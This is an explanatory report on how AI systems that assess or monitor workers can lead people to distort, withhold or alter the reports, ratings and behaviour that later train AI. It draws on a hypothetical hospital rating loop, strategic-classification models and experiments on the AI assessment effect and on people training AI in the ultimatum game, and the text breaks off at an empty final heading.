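# How AI monitoring of people can corrupt the human reports that AI learns from

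## How a system that judges people also learns from them

Employers increasingly use artificial intelligence to assess their workers. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot in cashiers' headsets that tracks whether they say please and thank you, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Workers in such jobs often also produce data that developers use to train AI systems, including written reports, ratings of chatbots' answers and traces of how they do their work. A person who knows that a record may count against her has a reason to change what goes into it. If she does, the next system learns from a less honest or less typical record.

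Researchers have studied parts of this problem under several names. In *performative prediction*, deploying a model changes the data it later receives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject. One branch, *strategic classification*, covers cases where people change their data to get a better result from a scoring rule. The review gives the example of a patient who exaggerates her symptoms at discharge because she knows that the hospital gives extra follow-up care to anyone its model marks as high-risk. In this report, a *reporter* is anyone whose statements, ratings or recorded behaviour an AI system uses, and a *scoring system* is an AI system that assesses or monitors people, with consequences for them.

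### The loop in one hospital

At a hypothetical hospital, nurses file an incident report when something goes wrong, such as a fall or a wrong dose. The hospital buys a system that uses these reports, the ward and the hour to estimate how often errors happen on each nurse's shifts. The system turns this estimate into a safety rating, which managers consider when they renew contracts. Once a year, the supplier retrains the system on the latest reports.

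The parts of this arrangement exist, but separately. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* describes a model that ranks incident reports in a Canadian health system to find the most severe, but does not rank staff. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports* (Teo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Singapore General Hospital of software that helps supervisors write up their investigations of falls and medication errors. Some employers also monitor clinical staff. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients.

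In a made-up example of the loop, wards A and B each have 40 medication errors in the year before the system arrives. Nurses on ward A report 30 of theirs, and nurses on ward B report 10. The system, trained on those reports, gives ward A's nurses the worse *score*, although the two wards are equally safe. The *consequence* is that managers decline to renew two fixed-term contracts on ward A, and news of the ratings spreads.

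Next year ward A again has 40 errors, but its nurses file only 15 reports. This is the *changed report*. The nurses mostly leave out errors made at night, when fewer colleagues are there to notice. The *stored record* for the two wards now contains 25 errors, down from 40. The hospital's managers see what looks like an improvement of more than a third, and they may well credit the scoring system with it. The *retrained model* learns this pattern and underestimates the risk at night. Its *new scores* therefore favour nurses who work nights over nurses who work days, which gives the day nurses the same reason to keep quiet that the night nurses had a year earlier.

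The step in this story where a consequence changes a report was already a problem in hospitals before AI. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, surveyed 872 nurses at an infectious disease hospital in China about needle injuries and other contact with patients' blood and body fluids. The nurses recalled 747 incidents over twelve months and had formally reported only half of them. Among the nurses with at least one incident, those on non-permanent contracts were about 30% more likely to have left something unreported, after adjustment for age, rank and other factors. Underreporting also rose with the number of night shifts. The survey can't show that job insecurity caused the underreporting, and not knowing the reporting procedure was more strongly associated with it than contract type was. Still, when researchers ask nurses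 directly, they repeatedly find fear of consequences. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of earlier studies, lists discipline, demotion, financial penalties and job loss among the things that nurses fear from filing a report. In one of the studies it covers, nurses also felt uneasy about who else could see what they had disclosed.

A model trained on incident reports has no other access to the incidents. *Beyond the report*, a study that used AI to analyse incident reports from maternity services, warns that such analysis ends up "amplifying, rather than correcting" the reporting system's omissions.

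Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem either. The developers of the Canadian model trained a version on older reports, tested it on newer ones and found broadly stable performance, but they acknowledge that this does not settle whether the nature or writing of the reports had changed over time. In the invented hospital, a model could become excellent at predicting which reports nurses will file next year while getting worse at predicting which errors they will make, and it would still score highly on a test that uses reports as the answer key. Whether the gap widens with each round of retraining or settles at some level is a question for formal models of the loop.

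### Distortion, withholding and selective exit

*Distortion* means changing a report so that it no longer matches what the reporter knows or would otherwise do. For example, a nurse on ward A gives a patient double the prescribed dose and writes that the dose was late. Her report enters the training data like any other, and the model learns that the ward has a problem with late doses.

*Withholding* means leaving information out, or moving it to a channel that nobody records. Her colleague makes a similar mistake, watches the patient for an hour and tells the charge nurse about it in the corridor. The people who need to know find out, but the model receives nothing. Withholding can also be open. In April 2026 Meta announced to its staff a programme that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI. After protests, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during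 sensitive tasks, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Each pause kept sensitive work out of the data with the company's permission.

*Selective exit* means that people leave the data altogether, so that those who remain are unrepresentative. Suppose the most scrupulous reporters on ward A find jobs at a hospital without ratings. Every report that still comes in may be perfectly true, and the record has nonetheless lost the people who used to write down the small mistakes. Fybish and Susnjak describe a loop of this type in which a group's share of the training data shrinks from one round to the next until, in extreme cases, the group disappears from it. Meta's programme may yet produce a mild version. The company suspended it after an engineer found that the collected data was accessible across the company, and indicated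 that participation would be optional if the programme returned. A model trained on volunteers would learn how people use computers from those who don't mind the recording. (Meta has not said whether it trained any model on what it had already collected.)

An auditor trying to repair the record later can compare a distorted report with the patient's chart. To find a withheld report, the auditor has to search charts that have no report attached. After a selective exit, the hospital's own files may contain no evidence, because the nurse now works, and makes any errors, somewhere else.

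### Sincere behaviour that misleads a model

Monitoring can make records misleading even when nobody lies. If the pharmacist shortens her appointments because her managers told her to, a log of their length is still accurate to the minute. But a model that learned from the log how long a patient with diabetes and heart disease needs would learn the wrong thing, because the log reflects the managers' target and no longer her judgement. Her behaviour is sincere but unrepresentative, since she would have acted differently without the monitoring.

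*The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (Saha, 2025) describes a similar effect in research on social media. When participants became aware that researchers were monitoring their accounts, some posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language. A system that estimated people's moods from those accounts would judge them calmer than they really were, even though deciding not to post is hardly lying. Saha cites the social media result as evidence for a prediction about chatbots. People confide in chatbots partly because the conversation feels private, so they may grow guarded once they believe that someone records and reuses what they type.

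The distinction matters in practice because threatening to punish false entries may deter the nurse who relabels a double dose, but it does nothing about the pharmacist's log, which contains no false entries.

Some gaps in reporting have little to do with fear or monitoring. The inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals whether their systems had captured cases of patient harm that its own earlier review had identified. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that they had missed half. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* suggests that many of these gaps were fairly innocent. In 46% of the missed events, staff had not thought of the event as harm, and in another 18%, it was not the hospital's practice to record such events. A hospital that introduces AI ratings therefore starts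 with an incomplete record, and it can't attribute missing reports to the ratings without knowing how many were missing before.

### The same people on both sides of oversight

"Oversight" here refers both to AI systems overseeing people, as when a scoring system rates nurses, and to people overseeing AI systems. To oversee AI systems, people need *oversight signals*, which are information used to judge whether a system works well and safely, such as ratings, complaints and incident reports.

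In the invented hospital, incident reports serve both purposes. Suppose the scoring system underrates the danger of night shifts, managers cut night staffing as a result, and a patient falls because nobody was near. The hospital's best chance of discovering the fault is an incident report from the nurse on duty, but filing it lowers her rating. Staying silent protects both her score and the system's reputation.

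Meta's programme put office workers in a comparable position. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. The employees whose typing was recorded would be those reviewers. Meta said that it would keep the data out of performance reviews, which would remove the most direct reason to behave differently if employees believed it. Some employees still had a reason to do so, because they feared that the data would help to build systems that could replace them. In the same week that news of the recording broke, Meta confirmed that it would lay off a tenth of its workforce.

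The overlap between monitoring people and learning from them began earlier among the contractors AI companies pay to label data and judge model output. According to Platformer, these raters are closely monitored and have little job security, much like the Facebook content moderators who could lose their jobs over a few errors in a week.

Their judgements matter because they help define what a chatbot treats as a good answer. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers have the model write two or more answers to the same question, and a person picks the best one. They use many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer. The chatbot then produces more answers, the reward model grades them, and training makes the highly graded kinds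 of answer more likely. The reward model does this grading because people could never read all the answers themselves.

A reward model gets its standards only from the ratings and whatever its designers built in. A rater whose employer scores her on how often she agrees with her colleagues may think answer A is correct but pick answer B, which is smoother, because she expects the others to choose it. The reward model then learns to predict her guess about what other raters prefer, and the chatbot learns to satisfy that guess. How far such choices shift the finished chatbot depends on how many raters make them and on the mathematics of the training.

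### What Campbell and Goodhart described

The American psychologist Donald Campbell was one of two social scientists who worked out the first half of this loop in the 1970s, for statistics that human officials read. Writing about the evaluation of government programmes, he argued that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to distort the process it is meant to monitor. His police example shows both effects, though people often remember only the first. Where superiors judged a police department by the share of crimes it solved, officers could make that share misleading by not recording citizens' complaints, or by not recording them until they had a culprit. The measure could also distort justice, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string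 of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal. He also advised evaluators to judge programmes rather than individual people, partly because people whose careers are at stake have the power to sabotage the evaluation.

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, devised his law with monetary policy in mind. It holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a humorous aside. In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he recalled that the economic shocks of 1973–74 would have weakened many monetary relationships anyway, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the ones authorities had chosen as targets. McIntyre (2000) explains the mechanism by noting that financial institutions can easily devise new types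 of assets. Money then moves into assets that the target does not count. The official figures can remain accurate throughout, which makes the original Goodhart case closer to withholding than to fraud. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated the law more generally, in the better-known wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In Campbell's and Goodhart's cases, the bad number misleads the people who read it, but they can learn to distrust it. A police chief who doubts the clearance rate can ask for other evidence, and the rate doesn't change what counts as a good officer. When a system scores people and also learns from their reports, distorted reports can change what it counts as good work. The reports that nurses trimmed to satisfy last year's score help determine what this year's score will reward. Abolishing the ratings would not fully undo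 this, because any model already trained on the trimmed reports would still reproduce their pattern wherever it was used next.

Two related problems also involve AI systems that affect their own training data. A recommender system receives clicks only on the items it shows, so its data is skewed even when every click is sincere. Models trained on AI-written text can get worse because machine output displaces human writing, even if people don't change what they report.

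## How people adjust what they say to an AI that assesses them

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides a mathematical model for working out who will respond to a target and by how much, which Goodhart's law does not. It opens with the example of a school that picks students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number is highly correlated with success at school. Once parents hear of this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody will read.

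The model is a game in which a designer moves first and publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then reads the rule and decides what to report about herself. If her true data are *x* and she reports *y*, the change costs her *c*(*x*, *y*), and she picks the *y* that maximises

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *f*(*y*) is 1 if the rule accepts that report and −1 if it rejects it. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so she changes her report only when she can reach acceptance for a cost below 2. If she would gain nothing either way, she stays honest. The designer can work all of this out beforehand, and looks for a rule that accepts the people who deserved it on their original data.

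### A pass mark of 70

Suppose an employer asks applicants to report their own skill on a scale from 0 to 100, and wants to hire everyone whose true score is 70 or more. Passing gives an applicant 2 units of benefit, and every 10 points of exaggeration takes away 1 unit through effort, discomfort and the risk of being caught. She will therefore exaggerate by any amount under 20 points if that lets her pass.

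If the employer publishes a pass mark of 70, every applicant with a true score above 50 claims at least 70. An applicant whose true score is 55 adds 15 points, which loses her 1.5 and gains her 2. An applicant at 45 would lose 2.5 for the same gain, so she tells the truth and fails. The employer hires everyone between 50 and 70 by mistake.

An employer who knows that applicants can add just under 20 points to their true scores can raise the required score to 90. Only applicants with true scores above 70 can then reach it.

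| True score | Claim when the mark is 70 | Result | Claim when the mark is 90 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | fails | 45 | fails |
| 55 | 70 | passes | 55 | fails |
| 65 | 70 | passes | 65 | fails |
| 75 | 75 | passes | 90 | passes, at a cost of 1.5 |
| 85 | 85 | passes | 90 | passes, at a cost of 0.5 |
| 95 | 95 | passes | 95 | passes |

The employer now hires the right people, except anyone at exactly 70, who would gain nothing by exaggerating. But applicants whose true score is 70 to 89 must lie or fail, even though they are qualified. For someone at 72, lying uses up 1.8 of the 2 that passing is worth. If lying troubles some applicants more than others, the mark of 90 also favours the less scrupulous among equally skilled people.

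The higher mark also doesn't make the reports more accurate. It moves the false claims from applicants between 50 and 70 to applicants between 70 and 90. The employer makes correct decisions, but from a record in which almost nobody appears to score in the 70s or 80s. An analyst who knew how far applicants would inflate their scores could infer that a claim of 90 usually means a true score above 70, but not what that score is. Hardt and colleagues count a rule as successful if it sorts people correctly, which is reasonable for an employer who only wants to hire. A developer who wants to train the next model on the applicants' reports also needs the reports to be true.

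Hardt and colleagues proved that the repair works for a broad class of cases, in which each state takes a certain amount of effort to reach and a person who overstates hers has to make up only the difference. If the designer knows how much effort each state takes, an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal mark from labelled examples. When the effort of moving between states can follow any pattern, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The researchers also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They modelled what a spammer would lose by toning a message down, since a message meant to spread malware is of little use without the link. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the modelled losses were only roughly right and spammers did only a little gaming.

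### Faking and improving

In this model, every change to a person's data counts as gaming, because the designer wants to judge the original data. That suits the example of the attic full of books, but not an applicant whose score improves because she learned something in a course. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) therefore studies a game in which people choose between improving their qualifications and manipulating their data, and a firm can try to influence that choice.

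The pass-mark example shows how the choice can go wrong. Suppose that every 10 points of real improvement takes 1.5 units of effort, while 10 points of exaggeration still takes 1. At a mark of 70, an applicant with a true score of 60 can pass by studying or by lying, and lying takes less effort. Raising the mark to 90 stops her from lying but also from studying, because reaching it by any combination of the two would take more effort than she is willing to make. If the employer instead keeps the mark at 70 and checks claims well enough that 10 points of exaggeration takes 2 units, studying becomes the better option.

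The nurses in the invented hospital face the same choice, but with a stronger incentive to mislead. A nurse can lower her recorded error rate by double-checking every dose or by not filing reports, and both produce the same score. Double-checking takes time and not filing saves it, so she would have a reason to stay silent even if nobody rated her. The standard model assumes that only dishonest reports burden the person making them, which fits a job application better than an incident report.

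### Secret and misunderstood rules

Few people can see the rule a system uses to score them. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons: credit-scoring companies such as FICO and Experian treat their models as trade secrets, some models are too complex for a human to interpret fully, and developers obscure others to protect people's data.

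Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy an unreliable defence against gaming, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Secrecy can also backfire. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who have to estimate a hidden rule from whatever data they can find. It defines the *price of opacity* as the extra error the designer suffers because people respond to their estimate instead of the true rule. The paper shows that even when the estimate is nearly right, people's responses can turn a small misunderstanding into many wrong decisions.

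The employer's pass mark of 90 works only because applicants know it and exaggerate their scores to reach it. If the employer kept the mark secret and a rumour put it at 80, applicants with true scores between 60 and 80 would claim 80. Those with scores between 80 and 89 would report honestly, thinking that was enough to pass. All of them would fail, including every qualified applicant with a true score below 90.

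Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, reach a similar conclusion about rules meant to equalise acceptance rates between groups. In their model, when such a rule is hidden, fewer qualified people get in and applicants put effort into changes that don't help them. But when the rule is published, applicants from the advantaged group can exploit it and widen the gap. As a compromise, they propose publishing a list of possible rules without revealing which one applies.

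People often misjudge the rule used to assess them, even when they can see it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 people a bar chart of how much weight an imaginary admissions system gave to each part of a college application. Participants were asked to divide 10 hours among the parts on behalf of a family member. When there were two parts of similar weight, 21 of 27 people found the best split, but only 1 of 24 did when there were four parts of unequal weight. On average, people in the four-part group gave the most important part about four hours too few, and 18 of them spent time on a LinkedIn profile, which was never worth it. The task was hypothetical, and people with a real application at stake might take more care. The study also didn't test whether people would lie to satisfy a rule.

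Ebrahimi and colleagues show that applicants who are bad at gaming an employer's assessment can help or hurt the employer, depending on who makes the mistakes. If unqualified applicants aim too low, the employer hires fewer of them. In other populations, qualified applicants fall short while unqualified ones overshoot and get hired, and the employer would have done better if applicants had calculated correctly.

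*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds more psychology to the model, mostly from prospect theory, which describes how people depart from strict calculation when they face risk. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and overestimate small chances. A designer who ignores these tendencies can guard against exaggeration that never happens, which shuts out honest qualified people (*over-defence*), or fail to guard against people who exaggerate more than a calculating person would (*under-defence*).

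By default, Lv and colleagues' model weighs losses 2.25 times as much as gains. If applicants in the pass-mark example weighed the downside of exaggerating this way, leaving out the rest of the model, the most they would be willing to add would fall from 20 points to about 9. At a mark of 90, everyone with a true score between 70 and 81 would then tell the truth and fail. Lv and colleagues also measured the loss of accuracy on standard datasets. On one about credit card defaults, a classifier designed for calculating applicants was right 76% of the time when applicants behaved that way and 70% of the time when they had the psychological biases. A classifier designed with the biases in mind reached 82% on the biased applicants. However, the researchers simulated the applicants using much the same psychology as they had built into the better classifier, so the results show how much a wrong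 assumption about people can reduce accuracy, but not which assumption is right.

*How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) compared the predictions of strategic classification models with responses from language models, so its results are not evidence about what people do.

### What people do when they expect an AI assessor

The models above assume that people know the rule or can estimate it from data, but many people know only that an AI will assess them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, tested the effect of that knowledge alone. In twelve studies with 13,342 participants, they mostly compared people who expected an AI or an algorithm to assess them with people who expected a human to. Those who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. The researchers call this the *AI assessment effect*.

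| Study | Participants | Measure | Expecting AI | Expecting a human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 278 freelancers applying for an event-planning job | Self-rating from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 | *d* = 0.25 |
| Study 1 | 513 people imagining a college application | Analytical approach to a task, 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 | *d* = 0.44 |
| Study 2 | 1,166 people, representative of the US, imagining a job application | Scale from 1 (thinking) to 7 (feeling) | 2.54 | 3.00 | *d* = 0.30 |
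| Study 3 | 1,138 people describing their approach to tasks, first sitting | Analytical approach to a task, 1 to 7 | 5.85 | 5.60 | *d* = 0.26 |
| Study 4 | 1,789 people applying to join a research pool | Sum of the ranks given to four analytical attributes (lower is more analytical) | 16 | 18 | *r* = 0.11 |
| Study 6 | 2,330 people doing the same ranking task | As in Study 4 | 18 | 20 | *r* = 0.15 |

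The effect size *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For *r*, which the researchers used for the rankings, 0.1 is small. Four more versions of Study 1 gave values of *d* between 0.22 and 0.72. The effect is therefore consistent but mostly modest, and the answers of people who expect an AI to assess them overlap heavily with the answers of people who expect a human to.

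The pilot had real applicants on Upwork, a freelancing platform, but the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment there. Study 4 randomly assigned people to expect assessment by a human or an algorithm. Participants wanted a place in an exclusive research pool and knew that their answers would decide whether they got one. They ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. A pretest had found the attributes about equally flattering. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four are at the top, 26 if all four are at the bottom, and 18 for an even mix. The median was 18 among people who expected a human and 16 among those who expected an algorithm, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

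In Study 2, the effect of AI assessment was stronger among younger people and not detectable above about age 62. People's attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and experience with job applications made no clear difference.

These comparisons leave open whether the AI makes people less accurate about themselves or the human does. Study 3 helps, because a third group described how they approached tasks without any mention of an assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the seven-point scale. People who expected a human assessor came out 0.18 higher and people who expected an AI 0.43 higher. Both kinds of assessor pulled people away from their ordinary self-description, and the AI pulled more than twice as far. (An ordinary self-description can be wrong too, but at least nobody in that group had a reason to impress an assessor.)

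Participants came back at least four days later, and many then faced the other kind of assessor, so the researchers could compare who would get a job under each. If an employer hired people who averaged above 6 on the analytical scale, 27% of participants would qualify only when they expected an AI assessor. The cut-off is only an illustration, although others gave similar patterns. Some of the 27% would probably have qualified in just one sitting anyway, because answers drift between sittings. The figure counts people whose self-descriptions would get them hired with an AI assessor but not with a human one, so it is not the share of candidates an AI would select.

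The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI favours analytical traits. In Study 1, participants rated how much their assessor would favour such traits. Ratings were higher for AI than for a human assessor (5.79 against 4.19, *d* = 1.23), a far larger gap than the one in how participants described their own approach. A statistical analysis also linked the belief to the behaviour. Because this correlation can't rule out other causes, the researchers then tested the effect of changing the belief.

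In Study 5a, one group had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong before they did the ranking task. Their median for the analytical attributes was 20, the same as for people who expected a human, while people who expected an algorithm and didn't do the exercise had a median of 18. In Study 5b, participants were told that algorithms may well be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and were asked to write down a reason why. They presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human. The evidence is weaker because many people quit when they saw the writing exercise. In Study 5a, 196 people dropped out of the group that had to write, compared with fewer than 30 from each of the others, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to reflect. Even so, the two studies are good evidence that people's expectations about the algorithm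 cause at least part of the effect.

Employers often tell applicants that an AI does the first rounds of assessment but a human makes the final decision. Study 6 tested this arrangement. Its median (19) fell between those for the AI alone and the human alone, so adding a human weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

An AI assessor does not always increase faking. Goergen and colleagues cite two studies of job interviews by Suen and Hung, in which faking rose or fell depending on the design of the AI's interface and whether a human interviewer was also involved.

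### Responding to an imagined rule

Participants assumed that the AI rewarded analytical people, although no designer had published such a rule. They based this assumption on a common idea of what machines are like. Strategic classification can partly account for this. If *f* in the formula stands for the rule a person believes the AI uses, the model correctly predicts the direction of the change. It also predicts that people will change their reports when that belief changes, as they did in Studies 5a and 5b.

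The size of the change is harder to explain. Ticking 7 on a questionnaire takes no more effort than ticking 5, so an applicant who cared only about being selected and thought the AI rewarded analytical people would tick 7 every time. Yet the average in Study 1 moved by less than half a point. Perhaps people dislike lying about themselves or don't fully trust their guess about what the AI rewards. Some may have answered sincerely, since Study 1 asked how they would approach a task, and a person can plan to work more logically because an algorithm will judge the result. Her answer would then be honest but unrepresentative of how she usually works, like the log of the pharmacist's shortened appointments.

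The model also explains little about where an imagined rule comes from. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had just played assessment games made by Equalture, an employment software company. The company had not told them who would assess them, and most suspected an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected it, the more they reported adjusting their behaviour, though the correlation was weak (0.12). So people may respond to an AI assessor that nobody has mentioned, or even to one that doesn't exist.

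This weakens the remedy of raising the pass mark, which works only if applicants exaggerate whatever the rule rewards. Suppose a hospital uses AI to find nurses who are good with frightened patients. Applicants who play down their intuition to please the algorithm reduce their chances of acceptance, and a higher pass mark would reject even more of the right people. Telling applicants what the system looks for would correct their mistake, but it would also tell them what to exaggerate. Study 5b suggests that this could happen readily, because participants who had a reason to think the algorithm might value intuition presented themselves as more intuitive than the human group did.

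Whether people expect an AI or a human to assess them can also affect answers that have little to do with being analytical. When answering exploratory questions in Study 3, people who expected an AI described themselves as less creative and less inclined to take risks than people who expected a human. They also said they put in less effort and gave less weight to ethical and social considerations. A company that relied on such answers would misjudge how much its employees care about doing the right thing.

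### A paid task with ChatGPT or a student as the judge

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, studied people doing a job rather than describing themselves on a questionnaire. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. About half learned that a graduate student would grade their captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. Both groups knew that the captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Workers earned a $1 bonus each time their assessor ranked a caption in the top 30% for that image. Because the same share of captions won a bonus in both groups, expecting a lenient assessor gave workers no reason to try less hard.

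The workers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, versus 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds, versus 94). They also pasted text into 20% of their captions, about twice the rate in the other group. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign that a worker had used an outside tool, such as a chatbot.

ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions out of 9, regardless of which assessor the writer had expected. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for it than to the others (6.05 against 6.32). The students gave slightly higher grades to the captions written for ChatGPT (5.07 against 4.97), although this difference came from only two of the three students.

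Much of the disagreement comes from length. An extra 100 characters raised the grades students gave by about a point and the grades ChatGPT gave by about half a point. Captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, which should have raised the students' grades by about 0.2 points, but the students graded them only 0.1 points higher. After adjusting for length, Almog and colleagues found that both the students and ChatGPT gave lower grades to captions written for an AI, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

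The researchers emphasise this adjusted result, but the choice of assessor changed how much people wrote, so holding length constant removes part of the assessor's effect. The adjusted figures show that workers who expected an AI wrote worse captions for their length. An employer who shared the students' standards and didn't adjust for length would have found those captions no worse. The students also preferred pasted captions. When Almog and colleagues compared typed captions only with typed ones, and pasted only with pasted, they found no significant difference in the students' grades, while ChatGPT still gave higher grades to the workers who had expected a human.

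Hardt's formula contains no term for who applies the rule. Here the criteria and the bonus were the same for everyone, but people still worked differently, possibly because they expected the assessors to like different things. Almog and colleagues suspect that workers kept their captions short for the students because they expected a human to prefer concise writing. If so, the workers guessed wrong. They may also have avoided pasting because they expected a human to disapprove of it. In another experiment, which Almog and colleagues cite, people evaluating applications to an NGO marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, without being told to.

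Pride may matter as well. Workers with a human assessor reported being happier about a high score, apart from the money, than workers assessed by ChatGPT (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale). If people put more care into work that another person will read, an employer who switches to AI grading loses some of that care even if nobody tries to game the grading. Employers may still be tempted to switch, because grading every caption cost $6,480 with the students and $11.67 with ChatGPT, plus a day of programming.

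AI developers also pay people to caption images, and use the captions to train models. If a developer had an AI check the captions and told the workers about it, the workers might write longer captions with less thought and paste in more machine-generated text. It is uncertain how much of the pasted text in the experiment came from a chatbot. Almog and colleagues offered each worker a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions as AI-generated. Of the 26 workers who had pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, half predicted that it would.

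## Withholding from an AI that learns from one's work

Job applicants present themselves differently to an AI because they expect it to judge them, but people can also change their behaviour for an AI that only learns from what they do. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this in five experiments with the ultimatum game, a standard bargaining task in economics. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

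The participants were responders. The researchers told some of them that an AI would learn from their choices how to make offers. Across the five experiments, these people rejected more unfair offers than people who heard nothing about training, even when only strangers would face the AI. When the researchers invited participants to play again with no AI learning from them, those who had trained an AI in the first session still rejected more unfair offers.

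### How much people gave up

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes their method more fully. In its first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers to split $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The responder's share ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed anything up to $3 as unfair. The training group saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" on the screen as a reminder. That group rejected more of the unfair offers than the other participants did, and about as many of the fair ones. The published test statistic implies a *d* of about 0.36, similar to many of the effects that Goergen and colleagues found among people who expected an AI assessor.

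Participants gave up real money, but very little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid out 5% of what the participant had earned in it. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer lowered her expected bonus from 17.5 cents to 12.5. The experiment shows that people will give up a few cents to teach an AI fairness, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with a salary at stake. The webcam picture may also have made some participants feel watched, and people who feel watched may act on their principles whether or not an AI is learning.

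Participants may not have been deliberately teaching the AI. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues told participants that the AI would learn how to respond to offers, and that they would make offers to it in a later session. A calculating person would accept low offers now, which earns money immediately and trains the AI to accept low offers later. Participants still rejected low offers, which suggests that they followed intuition. The researchers had not asked participants in the 2024 experiments about their motives, and Kool suggested in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that people may not have been thinking about the consequences.

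People with other motives could push an AI in another direction. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

When a responder rejects $2, her choice is sincere but unrepresentative, like the pharmacist's shortened appointments. Her choices are misleading for a developer who wants to predict how people bargain, but they may be better data than her usual ones for building an AI that makes offers people consider fair.

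This persistence makes it hard to find out how people would ordinarily choose. A developer who realised that the announcement had changed people's behaviour could collect more data from them with the training switched off, but if the first session had formed a habit, the new data would have the same bias.

### Only some people read the notice

Privacy laws increasingly require companies to tell people about AI training and ask for their consent. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested how such notices affect the training data. Some participants could choose whether to let an AI learn from their choices, and could read about how it would use them. Most opted in, and most didn't read the information. People who opted in without reading it made similar choices to people who knew nothing about any training. Those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. In a second experiment,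 people spent about as long reading brief notices as detailed ones, and both had similar effects on their choices.

Reading the consent notice was voluntary, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who reads one. Such people may be more conscientious than average and more easily offended by a bad offer, even without a notice. Whatever the reason, the developer's data is mixed.

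Suppose that 100 people opt in and 30 of them read the notice. Non-readers reject half of all $2 offers, and readers reject 70%. The overall rejection rate is 56%, which describes neither group. If the company then redesigns its website and 60 people read the notice, the rate rises to 62%. An analyst would conclude that the public had become stricter about fairness, although nobody's view of a fair offer had changed. The developer could correct for this by recording who read the notice, but a company that logs only consent could not tell readers from non-readers.

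These results also suggest that disclosure may not change behaviour across a whole workforce. If employees treat notices as these participants did, most will carry on as before. Only those who pay attention to the notices will change what they do, and they may be people whose knowledge the company most wants to record.

### What workers know and their employers don't

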